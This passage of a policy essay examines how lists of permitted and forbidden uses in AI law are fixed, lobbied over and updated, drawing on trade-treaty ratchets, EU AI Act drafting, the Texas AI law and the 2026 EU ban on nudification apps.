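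According to the European Commission, either kind of list can have a standstill or a ratchet. Zhang and Sasanabanchakul found that some governments add a standstill to a permitted list. A country can therefore choose a forbidden list without accepting a ratchet.

Viet Nam negotiated an exception to the CPTPP's ratchet for its first three years in the agreement, when only a standstill applied. Viet Nam has real caps like the one in the example. Foreigners may own at most 49% of a company that provides inland waterway transport, according to the World Trade Institute's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)* (2018). If Viet Nam had raised that cap to 60% in 2020, it could have returned to 49% in 2021. But it would have had to give the other members 90 days' notice, and it could not have taken the benefit away from a foreign company that had already acted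 on the higher cap.

The exception ended in January 2022. That May, Viet Nam's trade ministry told other ministries and provincial governments in writing that the principle of "no backwardness" now applied (Thu Vien Phap Luat, *Notes that the Ratchet Principle in the CPTPP's services and investment commitments*, 2022).

### Lenient officials and the oil companies

The best-known dispute over a listed restriction arose from a 1987 Canadian law that requires oil companies operating off Newfoundland to spend money on research and training in the province. NAFTA restricted such requirements, so Canada listed the law as an exception in NAFTA's first annex. The board that supervises offshore oil approved fairly undemanding spending plans for two projects, one before NAFTA took effect in 1994 and the other in 1997. In 2004, the board was worried that research spending was falling, so it set targets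 based on the industry average and required companies that fell short to pay the difference into a fund.

The companies challenged the targets in the Newfoundland courts and lost. They then went to a NAFTA tribunal, which ruled for them in 2012. Canada's entry also covered later measures under the 1987 law, as long as they were "consistent with" the law. Two of the three arbitrators decided that the targets also had to be consistent with the board's earlier, more lenient decisions, and that they went too far beyond those decisions. The third arbitrator, Sands, disagreed in his *Partial Dissenting Opinion*. In 2015 the tribunal ordered Canada to pay the companies about C$17 million.

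The ratchet in Article 1108 covers amendments to the listed law itself, so strictly speaking the arbitrators were not applying it. But ABLawg's *From Regulatory Chill to Regulatory Concussion* (2013), a commentary from the University of Calgary's law faculty, argued that they had created a second ratchet, under which a government that doesn't use all the power it has reserved may be unable to recover the rest. Canada lost even though all three NAFTA governments had agreed that later measures could be more demanding, as the legal researcher Alexandre Genest pointed out in a comment on UNCTAD's *Mobil v. Canada*.

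A regulator bound by such a ruling would have a reason to be strict from the start. If lenient conditions in the first AI licences limited what the regulator could require later, officials might impose harsh conditions before knowing whether those conditions were necessary.

UNCTAD noted soon after the ruling that few other disputes had tested these reservations, and such cases seem to have remained rare. This could mean that governments mostly obey ratchets, that they seldom want to reverse a reform, or that foreign companies don't find most reversals worth a lawsuit.

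### Credible reforms and abandoned trials

Supporters argue that ratchets make reforms believable. A government that wants a foreign company to build a factory has a strong reason to promise the company 60% ownership. Once the factory is built, the company can't move it, and the government has less reason to keep its promise. A company that expects this won't build the factory. The CPTPP generally lets investors take a government to arbitration for breaking the ratchet, which makes the promise more believable.

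Critics answer that governments will stop experimenting if they can't undo a trial. Suppose a reform is equally likely to do 10 units of good a year or 15 units of damage a year. If a ratchet makes the reform permanent, the average result over ten years is a loss of 25 units, so a sensible government won't try it. If the government can cancel the reform after one bad year, it will either gain 100 units over ten years or lose 15, an average gain of 42.5 units, so the trial is well worth making.

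The supporters reply that if the 10 units of good come from investment that arrives only when the reform looks permanent, a reversible trial would fail even though the permanent reform might succeed. A ratchet therefore makes most sense when a government already has a good idea of what its reform will do, but a government licensing new uses of AI is mostly guessing.

There is little evidence for either claim. The Trade Justice Movement's *Trade and services*, a page from a British campaign group, argues that ratchets and standstills make it hard for later governments to renationalise an industry or regulate it more strictly. But it doesn't identify any reforms that governments abandoned for this reason, and such decisions rarely leave a record. Viet Nam's letter suggests that many officials needed reminding of the ratchet, in which case it probably hadn't been deterring them.

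Research on investment treaties in general is only indirectly relevant. Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki (2021) pooled 74 studies and found that the treaties' effect on foreign investment was close to zero, which weakens the case that binding promises attract a lot of it. In a fairly clear example of a government holding back, New Zealand decided in 2013 to wait for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's plain cigarette packaging before finishing its own law, which it passed in 2016. The challenges did not involve a ratchet, but they show that the threat of a lawsuit can delay a health measure.

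### Buying back the promise on gambling

Under Article XXI of the GATS, a country can withdraw a promise once it is three years old, but it has to compensate the members affected. The country notifies the other WTO members, and any that claim to be affected can negotiate for promises in other sectors. If the talks fail, an affected member can request arbitration.

The United States used this procedure after it lost the case on online betting. The US trade office maintained in its *Q&A on Impact of U.S. Compensation Offer in GATS Article XXI Negotiations* that the country had never intended to open its gambling market. The United States gave notice on 8 May 2007, according to a European Parliament summary, and the EU registered its claim in June. The negotiators extended their deadline twice, according to the European Commission (2008), and the United States settled with Canada, the EU and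 Japan that December.

The settlement covered four services: warehousing outside ports and airports, private technical testing, private research and development, and the posting of letters abroad. USTR described it as a commitment "to maintain our liberalized markets" in these fields. The United States therefore settled mainly by promising not to close markets that were already open.

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, had warned that countries could take back a promise to open a service only after compensating their trading partners. The warning was correct, but the compensation cost the United States very little. A smaller country, or one that had already promised everything it allowed, would have less to offer as compensation.

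Antigua, which had brought the case, didn't settle. ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* reported that Antigua had separately asked to impose $3.443 billion in sanctions because the United States had not complied with the ruling. In December 2007 a WTO arbitrator allowed $21 million a year, which Antigua could collect by suspending its protection of American intellectual property. Ten years later it hadn't suspended that protection.

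A promise under the CPTPP is harder to take back, because a country can change its annexes only by amending the treaty, and the other members must agree.

### Could trade promises limit an AI licence?

A treaty ratchet would not usually stop a government from withdrawing a permission it had given to everyone. The CPTPP's ratchet mostly covers rules that treat foreign investors worse than others, certain demands on investors, and limits on whom they may appoint as managers. If a country licensed contract-signing agents in 2027 and banned them for both local and foreign developers in 2029, the ratchet would probably not apply. The European Commission says a country can introduce some rules even in a sector it has opened, such as capital requirements for banks and qualifications for certain professions.

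A promise of market access also rules out limits on the number of suppliers, even if they apply equally to domestic and foreign firms. A country could therefore require every developer to pass a safety test but might not be able to limit licences to five. A complete ban can count as a quota of zero, as it did in the gambling case, and the government would then need an exception, such as the one for public morals. The GATS also requires countries to administer their rules for opened sectors in a reasonable, objective and impartial way. The Trade Justice Movement objects that this lets trading partners judge what is reasonable. An AI regulator that published its criteria and gave reasons for refusals would be in a good position to defend itself.

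The Model AI Law requires a Chinese legal entity and a Chinese citizen in charge. These two nationality conditions raise harder questions. China has applied to join the CPTPP but is not a member, so its rules are only a test case here.

The CPTPP lets a country require foreign investors to set up their business under local law, unless this materially weakens their protection. A foreign developer could therefore meet the Model AI Law's first condition by forming a Chinese subsidiary. A developer that wanted to sell to Chinese customers online from abroad would be worse off. The International Trade Administration's *Reservations for Existing Measures and Liberalization Commitments* (2023) shows that NAFTA treated a requirement of local presence as a restriction that countries had to list.

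The condition on citizenship conflicts more directly with the agreement. Article 9.11 of the CPTPP forbids countries to require foreign-owned companies to appoint senior managers of a particular nationality, although a country may require a majority of the board to be its own nationals if the investor keeps control. China would have to reserve the condition in one of its annexes or rely on an exception, such as the one for national security. If it used the first annex, the ratchet would apply, so if China later dropped the condition for small developers as an experiment, it could not restore it for them. A reservation in the second annex would let China restore it.

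China's existing obligations need to be checked separately. Under its WTO schedule, much would depend on how officials classified the AI service and what China had promised for that sector.

A foreign developer might also sue if a regulator revoked its licence, because the CPTPP's definition of an investment can include licences and permits. But under the agreement, non-discriminatory measures to protect health, safety or the environment are not indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances", and disappointing an investor's expectations does not by itself breach the duty of fair treatment. A regulator that revoked a licence because the model failed a safety test would therefore have a strong defence. Its defence would be weaker if it had made the licence conditional on the developer handing its technology to a local company.

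### Ratchets in AI statutes

A legislature can also put a ratchet in its own AI law, so that the regulator can change a rule in only one direction, though the legislature can still amend the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, an official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and so could only narrow the law's coverage.

The EU's AI Act mostly makes restrictions, rather than permissions, hard to reverse. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*, the Commission may remove a use from the high-risk list only if the use no longer poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law.

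If software for ranking job applicants became so reliable that the Commission no longer considered it a significant risk, the Commission would still have to consider what applicants would lose if it removed the software from the list. The software would probably have to stay on the list if the AI Act gave applicants safeguards that no other law provided, but the Commission could remove it if the EU had meanwhile put equivalent safeguards into employment law.

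When the Commission assesses the risk, it must consider how easily people can correct or reverse the harm. It may not treat damage to health, safety or fundamental rights as easy to reverse. An official who wrongly leaves a use on the list causes expense and delay, which the EU evidently considers easier to correct.

The Commission can't add uses freely either, because a new one must belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The critics' argument about trade applies in reverse, since officials who know a use will be hard to remove may hesitate to add it on weak evidence.

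Article 7(3) doesn't bind the EU's legislators. In July 2026 they postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without having to show that the delay preserved the overall level of protection. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

### Systems already on the market

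A law that adds a restriction must also settle what happens to products already on sale and in use. Article 111 of the AI Act sets different rules for these products depending on what they do. The table is based on the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and, for general-purpose models, on SpringLex (2024), a website that reproduces EU law.

| Already on the market | When the new rules apply |
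|---|---|
| Systems for a banned use | From the date of the ban, with no exemption |
| Most high-risk systems | Only after a significant change to the design |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Systems released before 2 August 2026 that generate text, images, audio or video | By 2 December 2026, for the duty to mark their output |

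The exemption for high-risk systems covers future sales as well as copies that customers already own. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline may keep selling the same model without extra duties, as long as the design stays the same. A company could therefore sell its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 and still be selling it, exempt from the high-risk rules, in 2035.

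This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then to avoid improving the product. The effect may be smaller for software built on a general-purpose model, because the software's developer will probably want to replace the model long before 2035, and replacing it could count as a significant change. A simple scoring program may not need any changes for years.

Other laws on safety and discrimination still apply despite the exemption, and the EU's legislators can end it. But they would then be taking something away from companies that had followed the rules, which is usually harder than refusing it at the start.

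### Products people rely on and public weights

The AI Act's original explanation for sparing existing systems, reproduced by SpringLex, includes "ensuring continuity of the use of AI systems". A hospital that has organised its appointments around an AI system can't replace it quickly. Some people were distressed when Italy blocked the companion chatbot Replika, though few had relied on it for long. The longer a permission lasts, the more people lose when the government withdraws it, even if the government has full legal power to do so.

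Officials can reduce this burden by withdrawing a permission in stages. Viet Nam's temporary exception protected companies that had already acted on a reform while letting the government tighten the rules for newcomers. An AI regulator could stop new sales of a scheduling system immediately and give hospitals that already use it a year to replace it. Such a delay wouldn't work for a system that was about to cause serious harm.

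Expiry dates also help. Under the Model AI Law, developers could apply to renew a permit six months before it expired. The DigiChina translation doesn't set out a test for renewal, but a legislature could require the developer to justify the system again each time. Customers would know from the start that the permission might end.

None of this does much about a model whose weights are public. A developer can switch off a model within hours if it runs only on the developer's own computers, as Anthropic did when two of its models came under export controls in June 2026. Once people have downloaded the weights, the government can forbid companies to use them and order websites to take them down, but it can't find and delete every copy. Companies with a reputation to protect would probably stop using the model, but people who wanted it for something illegal would keep it.

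Under the EU's new ban on systems that make fake sexual images, developers must correct misuse that comes to light. What they must do depends partly on how they released the system, and the Official Journal of the European Union gives "open-source releases" as an example. A developer that has given up control of a model may therefore have to do less afterwards. Its main duty comes before release, when it must build in reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse, including attempts to bypass them without significant technical changes.

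A licensing law could treat the two kinds of release separately. The regulator might first license a model to run on the developer's own computers for a year, watch what people did with it, and only then decide whether the developer could publish the weights. Some dangerous uses would still appear only after publication, when people could retrain the model or remove its safeguards, and by then the regulator could not reverse its decision.

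## Who shapes what goes on the list

If a government can't easily revoke a permission, companies have a strong reason to influence the list before it becomes law. What they ask for depends on whether the list covers what is forbidden or what is permitted.

### What companies want from each list

Under a forbidden list, a company wants its product left off, or the entry worded too narrowly to cover it. Either outcome also benefits every company with a similar product, so they often lobby together through a trade association. Under a permitted list, a company has to get its product on the list, and companies already on it benefit if their rivals stay off.

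The incumbent may have more at stake than the newcomer. Suppose one company holds the only licence for software that screens job applicants and earns €100 million a year from it. If a second company gets a licence, prices fall and each earns €40 million. The newcomer would pay up to €40 million a year to get in, while the incumbent would pay up to €60 million to keep it out. Two competitors usually earn less between them than a monopolist would, so the incumbent usually has the larger stake. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because the state can keep new competitors out.

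Anyone may petition the FDA, and makers of brand-name drugs have often done so to oppose cheaper generic versions of their drugs. Michael Carrier and Daryl Wander (2012) found that the FDA rejected about four in five of the brand-name companies' petitions. But even a failed petition can earn a company more than it cost if it delays a rival by a few months.

Companies can also use a forbidden list against rivals. For instance, a developer that runs its models only on its own computers might support restrictions on publishing weights.

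Under either list, the people whom a not-yet-invented use of AI would harm or benefit have no lobby. Until someone asks for a change, which group the law protects depends on whether it allows or forbids unlisted uses.

This account would be wrong if companies facing a forbidden list mostly asked for more entries, or if licence holders welcomed new competitors. It also implies that legislators act faster on harms with visible victims than on hypothetical ones. AI law has plenty of evidence about lobbying over forbidden lists but very little about licence holders, because few AI products need a licence.

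### OpenAI's requests in 2022

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a white paper on the draft AI Act. The company argued that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself", although customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI said it could control those uses because it ran the model on its own computers and reviewed who signed up. It would not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might support using the model to suggest wording for a job advertisement.

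The draft exempted developers that ruled out high-risk uses, unless they had good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this would encourage developers not to look for misuse. That is a reasonable point, and Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar one about laws triggered by dangerous test results.

| OpenAI's request | What the EU adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems if the developer excludes high-risk uses, checks for misuse and acts against it | Separate duties for general-purpose models |
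| Drop a proposed high-risk entry for AI-generated text and video that could pass as authentic | No such entry; transparency duties instead |
| Require no new assessment after changes that make a system safer | No special exemption for safety changes |
| Limit the entries on jobs and education to systems that make or materially affect decisions | Broader entries, but an exemption for minor tasks |
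| Make it quick to add and remove high-risk uses | The Commission can do both, under conditions |

Perrigo (2023) obtained the white paper through freedom of information requests and published it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for" on the entry for generated content. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its views and that the law had changed substantially since then.

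The result matched OpenAI's request, which is good evidence that OpenAI was pleased with the outcome but weaker evidence that OpenAI caused it. Google and Microsoft were also arguing that the strictest duties should apply to companies that use a model for high-risk purposes. Legislators also had their own reasons to drop the entry on generated content, which was so broad that it could have covered any convincing letter written by a model.

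### The campaign over general-purpose AI

OpenAI was a minor participant in a larger campaign. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) that American technology companies had pressed EU institutions for years to leave general-purpose systems out of the Act. The US government helped by warning, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), that suppliers might know little about how customers used their systems and so would sometimes be unable to comply with the risk-management duties.

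*Byte by byte* (2023), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, counted meetings on AI. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 between January and mid-October 2023, of which 185 were with companies and trade associations and only about a tenth with civil society. Senior Commission officials held 97, including 84 with industry. Meta sent national governments a 134-page table that set its suggested wording beside the texts of the three EU institutions.

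These figures measure access, and a lobbyist can meet ten officials without persuading any of them. One would also expect officials to meet the companies that a law will regulate. But a small charity can't produce a 134-page table, so officials are likely to see many more drafting suggestions from industry.

The companies got only part of what they wanted. In March 2023 Parliament's lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, but by June Parliament had settled on lighter duties for foundation models. That autumn France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any rules for such models. France and Germany had promising developers of their own at the time, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Google wanted negotiators to reject an extra tier of duties for the most capable models. The final Act does not label general-purpose models high-risk, but it does set binding rules for them,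 including the extra tier.

### An exemption that companies apply to themselves

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, every system intended for a listed use was automatically high-risk. Uber complained that this covered all AI in employment, regardless of individual cases. Parliament then proposed letting companies opt out if they notified the authorities that their system posed no significant risk. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft liked the opt-out but not the notices, arguing that understaffed authorities would struggle to handle them. Microsoft wanted companies to keep their assessments and hand them over on request.

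The Commission offered a compromise that set conditions for the exemption and let companies decide whether they met them. Parliament's legal service objected that it "leaves wide room to producers to decide autonomously" whether their systems were high-risk, and more than a hundred civil society organisations also objected. The negotiators still agreed to the idea in principle in late October 2023.

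It became Article 6(3) of the Act. A system with a listed use escapes the high-risk category if it doesn't profile people, poses no significant risk and meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
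- it does only preparatory work for an assessment

The companies won the right to judge their own systems, but not in private, because the provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping the registration. The legislators streamlined registration to reduce costs in the revision they adopted in 2026, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces their reasons.

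The exemption gives companies a reason to understate what their products do. Software that sorts CVs into complete and incomplete sounds preparatory, but if it treats a CV with a career gap as incomplete, it may be screening out parents. Authorities can reclassify such a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but they first have to notice it among all the registered exemptions.

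### How discrimination became an optional risk

Lobbying is most visible in the drafts of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Thirteen experts wrote them, with comments from about 1,000 participants, according to Euronews (2025).

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among five risks that developers signing the Code would always have to assess. Digital rights campaigners wanted a broader entry. Commenting on the first draft, CDT (2024) asked the experts drafting the Code to remove "large-scale", because developers might neglect discrimination against small minorities, and objected to "illegal", because it was unclear how discrimination law applied to AI. Google and Microsoft wanted the risk made optional. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* found that the two companies made this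 request in identical wording in confidential papers.

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration" in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025). They explained that the compulsory list should cover risks specific to the most advanced models' capabilities, and that other laws, such as the GDPR, dealt better with some other risks.

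The AI Act gives this explanation some support by defining a systemic risk as specific to such capabilities. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, answered that a systemic risk can also come from how many people use a model. Caroli had helped write the Act as a parliamentary adviser, and the Act's lead negotiators made the same argument in a public letter. Both readings are plausible. An old, weak model can also discriminate, but it will affect millions of people only if it is widely used.

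The two companies made a specific request and the experts granted it within months, which is stronger evidence of influence than a count of meetings. Developers had also attended workshops with the experts that were closed to other participants, while civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. This does not prove that the companies persuaded the experts, who may have reached the same view by reading the Act. Views within the industry also differed. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, the company's comments on the third draft, still objected to the risks that remained compulsory.

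In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups warned that making a risk optional would also affect outside assessments, because assessors would examine only the risks the developer had selected. The final Code partly addressed the critics' concerns. Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, but ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, describes an initial search for other risks, and a developer can't simply leave discrimination out of that search.

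The third draft also made sexual images created without consent an optional risk. Sixteen months later, after "nudification" apps had spread and harmed many identifiable people, the EU banned systems that make such images. This fits the prediction that legislators act faster once they can see who has suffered.

### Machinery and the 2026 revision

The AI Act's first annex also lists regulated products in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts and medical devices, alongside the ordinary product law. They apply to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only if the EU writes them into the law for that sector.

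When the Commission proposed revising the Act in November 2025, machinery makers, with the German government's support, wanted to move machinery to Section B because they thought the Act duplicated existing safety rules. Medical device makers wanted the same for their products. The European Parliament backed a broad move, most national governments resisted, and talks broke down over it in late April 2026. The compromise in May moved only machinery. Medical devices may still move, because the Commission had already proposed this in a separate revision of medical device law.

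Two other changes helped the other manufacturers. The Commission may now limit duties under the AI Act if a product law already gives equivalent protection. The legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the definition no longer covers AI meant only for purposes such as convenience or better performance. Lifts remain on the product list, but AI that predicts when a lift will be busy would fall outside the definition, while AI that stops the doors closing on a passenger would fall inside it.

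Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compared the Commission's proposals for this and other digital laws with the demands of large technology companies and found many similarities. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* published the accusation that these companies shaped the proposals, with replies from companies and associations, some of which rejected it. However, the change to the product lists mainly benefited makers of industrial machines rather than large technology companies.

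Some people who wanted a lighter law were also disappointed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU had mostly delayed the rules. For example, the rules for high-risk AI in products now start in August 2028 instead of August 2027.

### How the Texas bill shrank

The Texas legislature replaced one kind of list of prohibitions with another. Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed HB 1709, the broad bill that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised, in December 2024. Besides the impact assessments, it would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Business groups and free-market think tanks complained about the cost, particularly for small companies.

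In March 2025 Capriglione filed a new bill, HB 149, which dropped the high-risk category and most of the duties on private companies. Governor Greg Abbott signed it that June, and it took effect in January 2026. It prohibits a few practices, such as building AI to encourage suicide or violence, and using AI to discriminate deliberately. It also bars government bodies from scoring citizens on their behaviour.

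Suppose an employer's software rejects most applicants over 50, although nobody intended it to. HB 1709 would have required the employer to look for this problem and take reasonable care to prevent it. Under the 2025 act, a discriminatory effect alone does not prove intent, so the applicants would have to rely on ordinary employment law.

The timing suggests that the objections worked, but Capriglione might have written a shorter bill without them, because the politics of AI had also changed. President Trump had revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety in January 2025. Colorado's governor had signed a law similar to HB 1709 in 2024 while asking legislators to improve it.

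### Measuring influence

Working backwards from the final law makes it easy to find requests that succeeded. A fair test would record everything that companies and their opponents asked for, including what they didn't get. Even OpenAI's five requests had mixed results when counted this way.

General research on lobbying is mixed on how much influence business has. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed nearly 1,700 comments on more than 30 American regulations and found that business commenters influenced the final rules while others did not. In the EU, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) studied 70 legislative proposals and found that business groups succeeded less often than citizens' groups. One reason is that business often defends the status quo, and by the time a proposal reaches the legislature, change is usually under way. Companies may therefore have more influence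 over the technical details of a list than over whether there is one.

Evidence specific to AI is thinner. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy, and 15 mentioned companies' power over which issues get discussed. Their answers are informed opinion rather than measurements of that power. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reported that the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. These figures cover lobbying on all digital laws and don't show what the companies gained from it.

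Trade agreements offer a longer record of industries getting their own entries. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman (1995) showed in a theoretical model that leaving out politically sensitive industries can make an otherwise impossible trade agreement acceptable to both governments. The American shipping industry and its unions, for example, have defended the 1920 law that reserves domestic routes for American ships, and they fought to keep shipping out of the 1988 trade agreement with Canada. In NAFTA, the United States listed shipping in the second annex, which allows new restrictions.

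Groups other than companies can also change a list. In Indonesia, religious organisations got the president to withdraw an entry on alcohol within weeks.

### Safeguards

The most common proposal is to publish the criteria for the list and the reasons for each entry. The drafts of the EU's Code did much of this. The second draft set out the considerations for choosing risks, such as whether the harm would be irreversible and whether a developer could realistically assess it, and each later draft explained the main changes. Critics could therefore see that discrimination had moved and argue against the stated reason. The final Code partly returned to fundamental rights, which may be a sign that this worked, although the experts who drafted it could have had other reasons.

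The negotiations that produced Article 6(3) took place largely in private. Corporate Europe Observatory and others have petitioned the EU to open such talks, and the European Ombudsman has asked Parliament to consider publishing the documents without waiting for requests.

Disclosure is most useful while the text can still change. OpenAI's white paper became public on 20 June 2023, nine months after the company sent it and six days after Parliament voted on its version of the Act. Germany's lobby register can be quicker, because it publishes lobbyists' papers without a journalist having to ask for them. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper published there, described the draft as still too complex and inflexible.

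But publication doesn't give the two sides equal resources. American agencies have to publish most proposed rules, accept comments from anyone and answer the significant ones, yet the Yackees still found a bias towards business. A legislature could pay for someone to represent people with no lobby, as some American states do for household electricity customers when companies ask to raise prices. The representative could object to an exemption before it harmed anyone, but would still have to guess which future uses were dangerous.

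A permitted list also needs protection against incumbents. In 2007 Congress told the FDA not to delay a generic drug because of a petition unless public health required it, and set a deadline for the agency to answer the petition. An AI licensing law could include the same rule, so that a licence holder could report a danger in a rival's system without automatically delaying the rival's application.

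## How lists are updated and how long it takes

Adding a ban to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act requires new legislation, which the Commission proposes and both the Parliament and the Council must approve. The Commission can add a high-risk use to Annex III itself through a delegated act, though either the Parliament or the Council can block it.

### Quick changes within eight areas

Under Article 7(1), the European Commission can add a use to Annex III only if the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. Under Article 7(2), the Commission must consider factors such as the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, what data it processes, and how much harm it has done or could do. The Commission interprets Article 7 as requiring "a demonstrable and comparable risk", so a use doesn't qualify just because it is new or the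 public is worried about it.

Annex III covers software that prices life and health insurance, but not car insurance. If the Commission found that pricing car insurance was just as risky, it could probably add that use by delegated act, because the area for essential services seems broad enough to include it. Companion chatbots don't obviously belong to any of the eight areas, so making them all high-risk would probably take legislation.

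Once the Commission has adopted a delegated act, Article 97 gives the Parliament and the Council three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The act takes effect sooner only if both say they won't object. The Commission's power to make these changes runs for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

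According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must assess both lists every year while it holds this power, but it can decide that they need no changes. It must review the eight areas by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that, though legislators could add an area earlier.

### The first yearly review

The Commission missed its first deadline, in August 2025, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The Commission published the review on 20 May 2026.

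The AI Act doesn't specify when a practice deserves a ban, so the European Commission worked out a test from the law's purpose. A new ban needs to meet at least two conditions:

1. The practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and no existing ban covers it.
2. A gap remains even after taking other EU laws into account.

The second condition keeps the list short. It was the reason the Commission didn't take up the suggested ban on AI for spreading malware.

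National governments mostly considered any change premature. Nine wrote that the bans needed no amendment, and seven said the same about Annex III. They pointed out that the bans had applied only since February 2025, that authorities couldn't enforce them until August 2026, and that the high-risk rules hadn't started to apply. This short experience is a good reason not to judge how well the existing entries work, but a weaker reason not to add new ones, since a government doesn't need experience with the ban on social scoring to decide whether to ban something else.

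The Commission also held a public consultation in June and July 2025, which drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and about 20% wanted changes to Annex III. The Commission counted everyone who skipped these questions as satisfied with the lists, so the figures don't show how many respondents supported them.

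The third source was the 3,791 incidents from the OECD's monitor. About two thirds of the incidents that officials examined closely concerned possible bans, and the rest concerned high-risk uses. The newest incidents dated from the end of May 2025, almost a year before the review came out, so the data didn't include any uses of AI that began in the second half of 2025.

The review's treatment of therapy chatbots shows how slowly the lists can respond to a new use. One government asked whether these chatbots should be high-risk, and many respondents raised the same concern about AI companions. Most of these chatbots match no listed use. The Commission noted that the most harmful ones might fall under the bans on manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, and that companies must tell users they are talking to a machine. It decided to collect more evidence "in the coming years".

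If these chatbots do need a new area, adding it could take years. The original AI Act came into force more than three years after the Commission proposed it. If the Commission recommended a new area in August 2028 and legislators took that long again, the area would come into force in late 2031. At the pace of the 2026 revision, it would come into force in the spring of 2029.

The Commission also declined, for now, to list AI that helps officials decide who gets a firearms licence, because it had little evidence of harm. Requiring such evidence is sensible for a use that has been common for years, but a new use has no record, so it will usually stay off the list until it has hurt people.

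The review identified one potential gap in the bans, for systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators had agreed to close this gap 13 days earlier.

### From scandal to ban

Apps that undress people in photographs have existed since at least 2019. They became an urgent political issue in Europe in January 2026 because of Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. *EU opens probe into Musk’s Grok over sexual AI deepfakes* (2026) reported that users could sexualise pictures of women and children with prompts as simple as "remove her clothes". *Grok’s AI porn must stop* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026), a statement from the liberal group in the European Parliament, said that one of the victims was a 14-year-old actress.

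It was unclear whether the EU could already ban such apps outright. IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* quotes the Slovak MEP Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová asking whether existing legislation covered them. The Commission could investigate X under the Digital Services Act, but that law mainly deals with how illegal content spreads on platforms. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued that a ban in the AI Act would fill the gap by holding the tools' providers and users responsible.

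The Commission's November 2025 proposal to revise the AI Act had not included such a ban. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the Council added one to its position in March, and Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Parliament also wanted one. The later dates in the table come mainly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

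| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the revision, without this ban |
| 8 January 2026 | Liberal members of the Parliament publicise their letter to the Commission about Grok |
| 15 January | 57 members from several parties call for a ban under the AI Act |
| 26 January | Commission announces an investigation of X over Grok |
| 13 March | Council adds the ban to its negotiating position |
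| 7 May | Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reach a deal |
| 16 June | Parliament approves it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions |
| 29 June | Council approves it |
| 24 July | EU publishes it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force three days later |
| 2 December | The ban starts to apply |

Legislators reached a deal four months after the letter about Grok, and the ban began to apply almost 11 months after the letter. About four of those 11 months came after the revision was in force, to give companies time to adapt.

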